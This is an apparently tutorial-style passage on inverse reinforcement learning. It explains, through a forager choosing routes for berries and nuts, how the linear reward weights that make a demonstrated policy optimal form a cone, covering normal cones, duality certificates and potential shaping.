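# The cone of linear reward weights that fit optimal demonstrations

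## What is observed, and what is inferred from it?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores each situation the agent can get into, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the behaviour is observed and the reward must be inferred. Stuart Russell proposed the problem informally in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave algorithms for three versions of it. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, sort these versions by whether the observer has the agent's full behaviour in a finite world, its full behaviour in an infinite one, or only some sample runs.

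The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* names "degeneracy" as a key issue in all three versions of the problem, meaning that a large set of rewards explains the same behaviour equally well. If the reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, the weights that fit the behaviour form a cone with its tip at zero. A narrower cone means that the behaviour reveals more about the agent's aims.

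*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave two motives for inferring a reward, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes: to model how animals and people learn, and to build agents that do well in a particular domain. For the second purpose, a reward has advantages over a copy of the behaviour, because it is often a much shorter description and it transfers better to new situations. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where replaying an expert's exact path would be useless because the traffic differs every time.

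### The decision process and its missing piece

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines it with six components. The first two are the set of states the agent can be in and the set of actions it can take. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action ("Markov" means that nothing earlier matters). An initial distribution gives the probability of starting in each state. The last two are the reward and a discount factor γ, which makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as one now. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

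A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in every state. The value of a policy is the discounted total reward it earns on average, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value. Several policies may be optimal, but at least one of them is always deterministic.

The observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the starting distribution, the discount factor and an expert's policy, but not the reward. The task is to find a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. This assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly and that the expert acts optimally. Real observers must estimate the policy from a finite number of runs, and real experts make mistakes; Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding". The basic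 geometry is easier to describe under both idealisations.

Most of what follows uses one small example. A forager leaves camp each morning by one of four routes. Route A yields four berries, route B three berries and two nuts, route C three nuts, and route D nothing. This is a decision process with one state (the camp) and four actions. The day ends with the walk, so discounting plays no part. The forager knows the country well, and she takes B. An observer who has walked all four routes knows what each one yields, but doesn't know how much she cares about berries and how much about nuts.

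### Rewards as weighted sums

Berries and nuts are the *features* of the example. In general a feature is a known numerical property of a state, or of a state and an action together, on which the reward may depend. Write φ(s) for the list of features of state s, and w for an equally long list of unknown weights. The linear assumption is that

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s),

where the dot is shorthand for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Abbeel and Ng define features on states, and note that features of state-action pairs raise no extra difficulty. The forager needs the second kind, since her harvest depends on which route she takes out of the one camp.

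Linearity pays off when one computes the value of a policy π. Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the states visited, and let E stand for the average over all the runs that the policy may produce:

value of π = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π).

The second expression substitutes the linear reward. The third moves the weights outside both the sum and the average, which is possible because they are the same at every step and in every run. The remaining factor is μ(π), the policy's *feature expectations*, which is the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. It depends only on the environment and the policy, not on the weights. For the forager, μ is the harvest, (4, 0) for route A and (3, 2) for route B.

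| Route | Berries | Nuts | Value with w = (1, 1) | Value with w = (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If berries and nuts matter equally to the forager, B is her best route. If a berry is worth three nuts, she should have taken A. So her choice of B carries some information about the weights.

It also follows that two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses this fact by searching for a policy whose μ lies within a small distance ε of the expert's. The value of such a policy is within ε of the expert's under every weight vector whose entries have absolute values summing to at most one. The true weights are assumed to meet this condition, so the algorithm can find a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert without identifying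 what the expert values.

Ng and Russell chose linear rewards largely for practical reasons. Nobody can list a reward for every state when the state space is huge or infinite, but a linear reward needs only k weights, however many states there are. The value of a policy is also linear in the weights, so "the expert's policy does at least as well as this other one" becomes a linear inequality. A linear program, a standard and fast kind of optimisation, can then search for weights that satisfy a whole list of these inequalities. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) reports that Ng and Russell also argued that the features can account for any nonlinearity. For example, if the forager tires of berries after three, her reward is no longer a fixed amount per berry, but it becomes linear again once the observer adds a third feature that counts berries beyond the first three.

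Abbeel and Ng started instead from the observation that most drivers can name what they attend to on a highway: the distance to the car in front, the speed, the lane, pedestrians. Both could drive, but they did not believe they could write down the exact trade-offs between these things. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) made the point more generally in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, writing that a reward is often hard to describe exactly, but it is usually easy to say what it must depend on. A reward with known features and unknown weights fits that situation rather well.

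The weak spot is the assumption that the features are known. Junca and Leiva remark that choosing the functions in advance can be difficult, and a feature that the observer leaves out can never receive a weight. Abbeel and Ng show that when the feature list is slightly wrong, their apprentice's shortfall against the expert grows at most in proportion to the largest error in the reward. But this guarantee about performance doesn't carry over to the weights. The linear model has lasted anyway, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces feature expectations before any particular method of inverse reinforcement learning.

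### The shape of what is possible

Each of the four routes is a point on a plot with berries on the horizontal axis and nuts on the vertical axis. The forager can reach other points, on average, by choosing between routes at random. If she tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between A and C, her average harvest is two berries and one and a half nuts, which is the midpoint of the segment from A to C. Abbeel and Ng mix any two policies in a similar way. The agent tosses a biased coin once, at the start, and then follows the chosen policy throughout. If the coin picks π₁ with probability λ, the feature expectations of the mixture are λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂), and this point moves along the segment from μ(π₂) to μ(π₁) as λ goes from 0 to 1.

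When the forager draws from all four routes, the reachable averages fill the quadrilateral with corners D, A, B and C. For example, no single route yields (3, 1), but the forager gets it on average by taking B with probability 1/2, A with probability 3/8 and D with probability 1/8. The point (3, 3) is out of reach because every route, and therefore every average of routes, satisfies berries + 3 × nuts ≤ 9, while (3, 3) would give 12. That inequality describes the edge from B to C, and 2 × berries + nuts ≤ 8 describes the edge from A to B. The other two edges reflect the fact that neither harvest can be negative.

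A set is *convex* if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The quadrilateral is convex because the forager can always mix. A *polytope* is the many-dimensional version of such a figure. We can describe it as all the weighted averages of finitely many points, or as a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities.

That a general decision process also yields a polytope is less obvious, since its policies make many choices, one after another, with chance events in between. The usual proof goes through the *occupancy measure*. For each state s and action a, let x(s,a) be the discounted number of times that a policy on average visits s and takes a there. Syed and colleagues point out that this is what feature expectations become when every state-action pair has its own feature. The visits have to balance. The discounted visits to a state must equal the chance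 of starting there plus the discounted flow arriving from elsewhere:

Σ_a x(s,a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′), with every x(s,a) ≥ 0.

Here α(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. Syed and colleagues prove that every x satisfying these conditions is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy picks action a in state s with probability x(s,a) divided by the sum of x(s,·) over all actions. The conditions are linear and the entries of x add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the occupancy measures form a bounded polytope. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners of this polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

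Feature expectations are weighted sums of occupancies, μ = Σ x(s,a)φ(s,a). Because this map is linear, it sends the polytope of occupancy measures to another polytope. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) calls this the feature expectations polytope and defines it as the set of all averages of the feature expectations of deterministic policies. In the forager's case, the occupancy measure is the list of four probabilities with which she takes the routes. All such lists together form a tetrahedron with one corner per route, and computing the expected berries and nuts for each list projects the tetrahedron onto the quadrilateral.

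The flattening loses information. A forager who takes A nine times and C eight times over seventeen days comes home with 36 berries and 24 nuts, and so does one who takes B twelve times and D five times. Any weights on berries and nuts give both foragers the same total reward, even though they behave quite differently.

Every corner of the feature-expectation polytope comes from some deterministic policy, but flattening can also place a deterministic policy on an edge or inside. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, gives an example with four departure bays and two criteria, in which the possible totals include (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The first four are the corners of a square. The last comes from a deterministic plan but lies in the middle of the top edge, so it can tie for best but can never be the only best.

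Convexity depends on which quantities are plotted for each policy. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies the set formed by fixing the reward and plotting each policy's values from every possible starting state. That set need not be convex. Syed and colleagues replace a coin-toss mixture of policies with a single policy that matches the mixture's totals for the given starting distribution, but the two may differ when the agent starts elsewhere.

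### Half-spaces and cones of weights

We can plot the weights on a separate sheet of paper, with w₁, the worth of a berry, on the horizontal axis and w₂, the worth of a nut, on the vertical axis. Each point is a possible set of tastes. Route A is worth at least zero when 4w₁ ≥ 0, which is true on the right half of the sheet, including the vertical axis. This region is a *half-space*, meaning all the weight vectors on one side of a line through zero (or of a plane, when there are three features). In symbols, it is all w with w·v ≥ 0 for some fixed v. Requiring route C to be worth at least zero gives a second half-space, the upper half of the sheet. The two overlap in the upper right quarter, where neither berries nor nuts have negative worth.

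That quarter is convex, and it is also a *cone*, which means that it contains every nonnegative multiple of each weight vector in it. The quadrilateral of harvests is convex but not a cone, because doubling (3, 2) gives (6, 4), which no route or mixture of routes can supply. Sets of weights naturally form cones because the scale of a reward is arbitrary. If the forager cared twice as much about everything, all four values would double and she would still take the same route.

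Drawing w as an arrow on the sheet of harvests connects the two sheets. The value w·μ grows as μ moves in the direction of the arrow and stays constant along any line at right angles to it, so the best harvests lie furthest out in that direction. For w = (1, 1), the only furthest point is B. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* defines a corner this way, as a point that beats all the others for some choice of weights. A mixture can't beat its best ingredient, because its value is an average of its ingredients' values. If the forager is choosing optimally when she takes B, then either her weights are all zero and every route ties, or they point in a direction in which no part of the quadrilateral lies further out than (3, 2).

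## Which weights make the demonstrated policy optimal?

The forager takes route B, which yields three berries and two nuts, so B must be worth at least as much to her as each of the other routes. These three comparisons determine which weights make her choice optimal.

| B compared with | Difference in harvest | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 2) | −w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0, so w₂ ≥ w₁/2 |
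| C | (3, −1) | 3w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0, so w₂ ≤ 3w₁ |
| D | (3, 2) | 3w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0 |

The inequality for D is redundant because its left side is 9/5 times the first left side plus 8/5 times the second, so it is nonnegative whenever they both are. The other two inequalities leave a wedge between the ray through (2, 1), where A and B tie, and the ray through (1, 3), where B and C tie. The cosine of the angle between these rays is (2·1 + 1·3)/(√5·√10) = 1/√2, so the wedge is 45 degrees wide. Unless she cares about neither food, a berry is worth between a third of a nut and two nuts to her.

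This wedge is the *consistent cone*, the set of all weight vectors under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the behavioural equivalence class of the policy. The term "equivalence" is not quite exact, because weights on the edge of the wedge also make a different route optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the corresponding set for rewards that need not be built from a few features, and call it the feasible reward set.

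An expert who acts over many steps has far more than three alternatives. Ten states with four actions each allow 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, more than a million. Ng and Russell's condition reduces the comparison with all these policies to thirty inequalities, one for each of the three actions the expert doesn't take in each state.

### One deviation at a time

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell begin with a finite world and a reward that depends only on the state. We can relabel the actions in each state so that the expert's choice is always a₁. Let R be the column of rewards, one per state, and let P_a be the matrix whose row s lists the probabilities of the next states after action a in state s. Let V be the column of values that the expert's policy earns from each starting state.

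The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next. This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, and we can solve it for V:

V = R + γP_a₁V, so V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below one. It equals the sum I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, and its entry in row s and column s′ is the discounted number of visits that the expert pays to s′ after starting in s. Multiplying by R attaches a reward to each visit.

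Suppose now that the expert takes some other action a once, in state s, and returns to the usual policy afterwards. Reinforcement learning writes the value of doing this as Q(s,a):

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ P_a(s,s′)V(s′).

If the expert's policy is optimal, no such deviation can beat V(s). The immediate reward R(s) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, as does the factor γ. What remains is P_a₁V ≥ P_aV, entry by entry, and substituting the solution for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

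(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry, for every action a.

Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from Seoul National University, give the same short derivation up to the comparison P_a₁V ≥ P_aV.

Suppose the forager has two campsites, one by the river and one in a grove, and decides each day where to sleep next. She always chooses the grove. If the river is the first state and the grove the second, both rows of P_a₁ are (0, 1), and both rows of P_a, the matrix for choosing the river, are (1, 0). At γ = 0.9, the inverse has rows (1, 9) and (0, 10). The first row means that, starting from the river, she spends one night there and a discounted total of nine in the grove. Each row of P_a₁ − P_a is (−1, 1), and multiplying it by the inverse gives (−1, 1) again. The condition therefore reduces to R(grove) − R(river) ≥ 0, so her behaviour shows only that she likes the grove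 at least as much as the river.

Although the condition only checks single deviations, it also rules out gains from policies that depart from the expert's at many steps, including those that accept a loss at one step for a gain later. Suppose the expert follows a rival policy for n steps and then returns to her own. If n = 1, this is a single deviation, which by assumption gains nothing. If n is larger, the last departure is a single deviation from whatever state the earlier ones led to, so undoing it can't lower the total. Following the rival for n steps is therefore never better than following it for n − 1, and by induction no finite number of steps beats the expert's policy. Rewards after step n contribute at most a constant times γⁿ to the total, which vanishes as n grows, so following the rival policy forever can't do better either.

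The policy-improvement argument shows that Ng and Russell's condition is also necessary, which is easier to prove than sufficiency. If some action a in state s has Q(s,a) > V(s), then taking a on the first visit to s already improves on the expert's policy. Tel Aviv University's *Algorithms*, a page of course slides, adds that the same is true at every later visit, so always taking a in s is better still.

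The forager's harvest depends on the route and not only on the place she starts from, so her case needs a slightly longer formula. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, prove it in full. Write R_π for the column of rewards that the expert's actions earn, R_a for the column that action a would earn, and T_π and T_a for the matching transition matrices. The condition becomes

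R_π − R_a + γ(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R_π ≥ 0.

The immediate rewards no longer cancel. In the original example, all four routes lead to the same place, the end of the day, so T_π − T_a is zero and the condition reduces to R_π − R_a ≥ 0, which is the comparison in the table above.

### From rewards to weights

The condition so far constrains a reward for every state. To turn it into a condition on weights, stack the feature lists of all states into a matrix Φ, one row per state, so that R = Φw. Then

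(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹Φw ≥ 0.

Each state contributes one inequality for every action that the expert doesn't take, which makes |S|(|A| − 1) in total.

The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹Φ has a simple meaning: its row s holds the feature expectations of the expert's policy when it starts in s. Brown and Niekum use this to write the theorem without matrices. Let μ^(s,a) be the feature expectations that result from taking action a in state s and following the expert's policy from then on. Their Theorem 1 describes the consistent cone as the set of weights with

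w·(μ^(s,a) − μ^(s,b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every optimal action a in s, and every action b. Each line is a half-space, and the cone is where they all overlap. The phrase "every optimal action" looks circular, because the observer doesn't know the reward. Brown and Niekum avoid the circle by assuming that an expert with several optimal actions in a state takes all of them equally often, so the optimal actions are simply the ones that the expert uses.

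They work through a grid of two rows and three columns. The top left cell ends the run, the top middle cell is grey, and the other cells are white. The two features record whether a cell is white or grey, and γ is 0.9. From the top right corner the expert could reach the end in two moves by crossing the grey cell, but instead goes down, along the bottom row and up again, passing only white cells. Comparing the two paths gives

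w_white(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w_white + γw_grey + γ²w_white,

which simplifies to (1 + γ² + γ³)w_white ≥ w_grey, or 2.539 w_white ≥ w_grey. The expert also heads for the exit instead of wandering about, which requires w_white ≤ 0. These two inequalities describe the whole cone, although six cells with four actions each could have supplied eighteen. White cells cost the expert something, and a grey cell costs at least two and a half times as much. Plotted with the white weight on one axis and the grey weight on the other, the cone is about 21.5 degrees wide.

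### The normal cone

The polytope of feature expectations leads to a shorter derivation. A policy's value is w·μ, so the expert's policy is optimal exactly when w·μ_E is at least w·μ for every μ that some policy can reach:

w·(μ_E − μ) ≥ 0 for every μ in the feature-expectation polytope.

The weights that satisfy this condition form the *normal cone* of the polytope at μ_E, which is the set of directions in which no other point of the polytope lies further out than μ_E. We only need to compare μ_E with the corners, because every other point is a weighted average of corners and its reward can't exceed the highest reward among them.

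We can read the forager's cone directly from the picture. The edges that meet at B lie on the lines 2 × berries + nuts = 8 and berries + 3 × nuts = 9, whose coefficients, (2, 1) and (1, 3), give the two rays that bound her cone. The same method works at the corners of other polytopes: the normal cone consists of all sums of nonnegative multiples of the outward arrows perpendicular to the flat sides that meet there. In two dimensions, sharper corners therefore have wider cones. The quadrilateral's inner angle at B is 135 degrees, so her cone is 180 − 135 = 45 degrees wide. Her cone would have been about 117 degrees wide if she had taken A, about 108 for C and exactly 90 for D, so the four cones together cover all 360 degrees.

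The set is a convex cone. Suppose w and w′ both satisfy all the inequalities, and let d be any of the differences μ_E − μ. For every c ≥ 0, (cw)·d = c(w·d) ≥ 0, so the set contains every nonnegative multiple of its members, including the zero vector (c = 0). Also, (w + w′)·d = w·d + w′·d ≥ 0, so the set contains the sum of any two members. It therefore contains the whole segment from w to w′, because each point λw + (1 − λ)w′ with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 is a sum of nonnegative multiples of members.

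How much more the cone contains depends on where μ_E lies in the polytope. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this using the vectors that define the half-spaces. For route B these are (−1, 2), (3, −1) and (3, 2). The triangle with these corners doesn't contain (0, 0), so some weights make the expert's policy strictly better than every alternative. If (0, 0) lies on the boundary of the vectors' convex hull, nonzero weights can still fit, but the expert's policy only ties for best. If (0, 0) lies strictly inside the hull, no nonzero weights fit.

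The forager could produce both of the poorer outcomes. If she tossed a coin each morning between A and B, her average harvest would lie partway along an edge, and only weights on the ray (2, 1) would explain her indifference. The coin's odds don't matter as long as she uses both routes. Metelli and colleagues make the general point that it matters only whether the expert ever takes an action, since a rational expert gives positive probability only to optimal actions. If she instead took a fifth route that yielded one berry and one nut, her harvest (1, 1) would lie inside the quadrilateral, and only zero weights would make that route optimal. This last case requires features, like berries and nuts, that can't express a reward that is the same in every state, because such a reward makes every policy optimal. Komanduru and Honorio describe the case for rewards that vary freely from state to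 state, but it can't arise there because those rewards include the constant ones.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use the normal cone of the occupancy polytope, in which every state-action pair has its own reward. They keep only the nonnegative rewards that sum to one, which fixes the arbitrary scale and makes the set bounded. Linear features instead restrict the cone to rewards of the form w·φ(s,a). The consistent cone in weight space therefore contains exactly the weight vectors whose rewards lie in the normal cone at the expert's occupancy measure.

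The occupancy polytope also explains why thirty inequalities can replace comparisons with a million policies. As long as every policy visits every state, changing the expert's action in a single state moves the occupancy measure along an edge to a neighbouring corner. If a linear function is no higher at any neighbouring corner than at the expert's, it is no higher at any other corner. In the forager's tetrahedron, each corner neighbours the other three, so the table includes a line for D even though D and B are opposite corners of the quadrilateral formed by flattening the tetrahedron.

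### A value function as a certificate

Finding the best policy for known weights is itself a linear program: maximise the sum of x(s,a) w·φ(s,a) over all occupancy measures x. Every linear program has a partner, its *dual*, whose solutions set limits on the original. Here the dual has one unknown v(s) for each state, and it asks for the smallest value of Σ_s α(s)v(s), where α is the starting distribution, such that

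v(s) ≥ w·φ(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,a)v(s′) for every state s and action a.

The numbers v(s) are ceilings. Each is at least as high as what any action earns at once plus the discounted ceiling of the next state. To see what they limit, multiply each inequality by x(s,a) for some policy and add them all up. The balance equations for x (visits to a state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals) cancel almost everything that involves v, and what remains is

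Σ_s α(s)v(s) ≥ w·μ.

Any v that passes the test therefore caps the value of every policy at once. If the expert's own value reaches the cap, the expert's policy is optimal, and v is the proof. Strong duality, a standard theorem of linear programming, supplies the other direction: whenever the expert's policy is optimal, some v makes the cap exact. The optimal value function is one such v. So w lies in the normal cone if and only if there is a v that satisfies all the inequalities and also

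Σ_s α(s)v(s) = w·μ_E.

For the forager, v is a single number that must be at least the value of each route and equal to the value of B. With w = (1, 1), v = 5 meets both conditions. With w = (3, 1), B is worth 11 and A is worth 12, so v would have to equal 11 and be at least 12, which means no certificate exists.

Kim and colleagues describe their feasible reward set in this form. It is practical because the conditions are linear in w and v together, so a solver can search for both at once, with one inequality per state-action pair and a single equation. The solver doesn't need a matrix inverse or a list of rival policies, and the only information it needs about the expert is the feature expectations.

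The certificate also yields a recipe for every reward that fits. Let A(s,a) ≥ 0 be the gap between the two sides of each inequality. Then

reward(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,a)v(s′) − A(s,a).

For any choice of v, the expert's policy is optimal if we subtract a penalty A that is zero for the actions the expert takes and nonnegative for the others. Metelli and colleagues use this form for problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, with separate functions for each step. When the reward must be a weighted sum of given features, the form still holds, but only some choices of v and A produce such a reward.

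Duality also applies in worlds where Ng and Russell's matrices would be infinite. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) let states and actions range over closed, bounded regions of ordinary space, and they minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. They assume that small changes in state or action cause only proportionally small changes in the cost and the transition probabilities. Sums become integrals, the column v becomes a function, and each of the infinitely many state-action pairs has its own inequality. They prove that the costs under which the expert is optimal still form a convex cone, and that the cone is closed, so the limit of a sequence of fitting costs also fits. When the world is finite and the expert always takes a₁, their conditions reduce to the linear programs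 derived from Ng and Russell's work.

A computer can satisfy infinitely many conditions only approximately, so they also bound the effect of a small error. If a cost and its certificate violate the conditions by at most ε, the expert's policy is within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of optimal under that cost, or 11ε at γ = 0.9.

The set of feature expectations can also have curved sides instead of flat ones. Suppose the forager could set out in any direction, and her possible harvests filled a quarter of a disc. Each harvest on the curved rim would be best for only one ratio of the two weights, so her choice on a single morning would determine that ratio exactly.

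### States the expert never visits

The descriptions so far don't always give the same set of weights. Ng and Russell's condition compares actions in every state, including states the expert never reaches. The normal cone and the certificate concern only the value from the starting distribution. A policy that is optimal from every state is also optimal from any starting distribution, so Ng and Russell's cone always lies inside the normal cone.

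The two sets of weights coincide if the expert reaches every state with positive probability. Suppose that, under some weights, a better action were available in state s. If the expert sometimes reaches s, switching to that action would raise the starting value too, so those weights would not be in the normal cone either. If the expert never reaches s, the switch does not change the starting value.

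A small addition to the example shows the gap. Suppose route D leads to a clearing where the forager may pick one berry, one nut or nothing. She never goes there, but she plans to pick the nut if she does. There is still no discounting. The new harvests (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on edges of the old quadrilateral, so they change neither the polytope nor the normal cone at B, which is 45 degrees wide. Ng and Russell's condition also applies in the clearing, where her plan is optimal only if w₂ ≥ w₁. This cuts the cone down to the wedge between (1, 1) and (1, 3), which is about 27 degrees wide. If she planned to pick the berry instead, the condition would leave the other part, about 18 degrees wide, even though her actual harvest would be the same.

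Deleting the inequalities for unvisited states to repair the mismatch can admit weights under which the demonstration is not optimal. Suppose the clearing held five nuts and the forager planned to walk past them. With weights (1, 2), B is worth 7, A is worth 4, C is worth 6, and D followed by her own plan is worth nothing. Every one-step deviation at the camp looks worse than B, yet taking D and picking up the nuts would be worth 10. A one-step comparison values a detour by what the expert would do afterwards, which may be a poor guide off the expert's path. The certificate avoids this problem because v at the clearing must be at least as large as what any policy could earn there.

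Brown and Niekum's grid has a gap of the same kind, though it involves no foolish plans. They consider a single run that never passes through the top right cell. This run shows that both colours have weights of at most zero and that grey is no better than white, but not how much worse grey is. Its cone is 45 degrees wide, compared with 21.5 degrees for the full policy. A single run starting in the top right cell would have given the narrower cone.

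The right set depends on what the observer can find out. Metelli and colleagues let the learner ask the expert what to do in any state, so it makes sense to require optimality everywhere. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli note that most formulations had been built for learners who can question the expert at will, and they instead study learners who have only a fixed set of recorded runs. Later work relaxed the definition accordingly. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) gives an explicit form of the feasible set in which the reward may favour actions the expert wouldn't take in states the expert has zero probability of reaching, since this can't affect the expected return. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) also requires the expert's policy to be optimal only from the starting distribution, and notes that earlier definitions were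 more restrictive because they assumed an expert policy in every state.

The normal cone is the safer choice for an observer who only watches. Ng and Russell's condition requires the expert's action in every state, and a wrong guess about an unobserved action can exclude the true weights. The original example requires no guessing because the forager starts every morning at the camp, the only state where she has a choice, so every description gives the same 45 degrees.

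## Why does the zero reward always fit, and which other weights say nothing?

Every inequality that describes the forager's cone has the form w·v ≥ 0, where v is a difference between two harvests. If she cares about neither berries nor nuts, w is zero, so w·v = 0 for any v and every inequality holds with equality. The zero vector sits at the apex of the wedge, where the two bounding rays start. Watching her for another season, or in a valley with different routes, can't rule it out, because new observations only add inequalities of the same form.

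The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, counts the zero reward among the solutions that are "just silly", because it makes all policies optimal. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) study how to test whether a robot's values match a person's. They remark that assuming the robot is rational rules out no policy, since every policy is rational under the zero reward. Only zero weights fit the forager's imagined fifth route, with one berry and one nut. An observer who accepts zero weights as the explanation learns nothing from her choice. Rejecting them lets the observer conclude that she is choosing badly, or that she wants something other than berries and nuts.

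The observer can remove both zero and the arbitrary scale by considering only weight vectors of length one. The sign is not arbitrary, because under (−1, −1) her best route is D. Requiring length one shrinks the wedge to a 45-degree arc of the unit circle and excludes zero, whose length is zero. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form of this restriction, keeping at most one vector from each ray, which also excludes zero.

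A linear program can't search an arc, because an arc isn't convex. Limiting each weight to between −1 and 1 instead gives a convex set, but that set includes the zero reward again. For the forager, the observer can more simply set the worth of a berry to 1, which rules out the zero reward. This works because all the nonzero weights in her cone give berries a positive worth. A nut is then worth between 1/2 and 3.

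### Weights that give every policy the same value

Some nonzero rewards are as uninformative as zero. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be nonnegative and sum to one. With ten states and four actions, a reward of 1/40 for every state-action pair meets this condition. But in a task that never ends, every policy collects the same total of such a reward, so all policies are optimal, just as they are under the zero reward.

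The weights that give every policy the same value make up the *lineality space* of the cone, which is the set of vectors w for which both w and −w lie in the cone. If both w and −w fit the demonstration, then w·(μ_E − μ) is at least zero and at most zero for every reachable μ, so it is zero and all policies have the same value under w. Conversely, if all policies have the same value under w, then both w and −w fit. The lineality space therefore depends on the environment and the features, not on what the expert does.

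Its dimension follows from the same equation. The vector w has to be at right angles to every difference between two points of the feature-expectation polytope, and those differences span as many dimensions as the polytope has. So

dimension of the lineality space = number of features − dimension of the polytope.

The forager example has two features and a two-dimensional quadrilateral, so its lineality space contains only the zero vector. Suppose she instead chooses between two campsites, with one feature counting nights by the river and the other counting nights in the grove. She spends the first night by the river, and γ = 0.9. The discounted totals are (1, 9) if she always chooses the grove and (10, 0) if she always stays by the river. All other policies lie on the segment between these points, because the two discounted totals always add up to 10. The polytope is therefore one-dimensional,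 which leaves a one-dimensional lineality space containing the rewards that value both sites equally. Her cone, R(grove) ≥ R(river), is a half-plane bordered by this line.

Adding a third feature to the route example, equal to one on every route, has a similar effect. The harvests become (4, 0, 1), (3, 2, 1), (0, 3, 1) and (0, 0, 1), which still lie in one plane. The third weight is free, and the cone changes from a wedge with a tip into a shape like a half-open book, with the lineality space as its spine. The weights (1, 1, −100) fit as well as (1, 1, 0) and rank the routes in the same order, so adding a member of the lineality space to a good answer does no harm here. On its own, (0, 0, 1) is useless because it gives every route the same reward. It has length one, so fixing the length doesn't remove it. The observer has to drop the third feature or set its weight to zero.

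When every state-action pair has its own feature, there are |S||A| features, and the |S| balance equations tie them together. If the agent can reach every state, the occupancy measures therefore fill |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, the number that Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give. The lineality space has the remaining |S| dimensions, one free number v(s) per state. Its members are the rewards

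v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,a)v(s′),

which is the recipe from the value-function certificate with all the penalties A(s,a) set to zero. Adding such a reward to another one is known as potential shaping, and v is the potential.

If v = 0 for the river and v = 10 for the grove, staying by the river earns 0, moving to the grove earns 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9, staying in the grove earns 10 − 9 = 1, and moving back earns 10. Although these rewards differ, a forager who starts by the river and moves to the grove for good earns −9 at first and then a discounted total of 9, for a total of zero. One who goes back and forth also gets zero, because each 10 comes one step after a −9, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the loss.

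*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the normal cone is the sum of this subspace and the set of nonnegative combinations of the constraints that hold with equality at the expert's point. In an ordinary decision process, those are the constraints x(s,a) ≥ 0 for the actions the expert never takes, and their combinations correspond to the penalties in the recipe. All the information that optimal behaviour gives about the reward is in these penalties. Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the state that an action leads to. This enlarges the lineality space further, because reward can shift between the possible next states without changing the average.

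### When a constant stops being harmless

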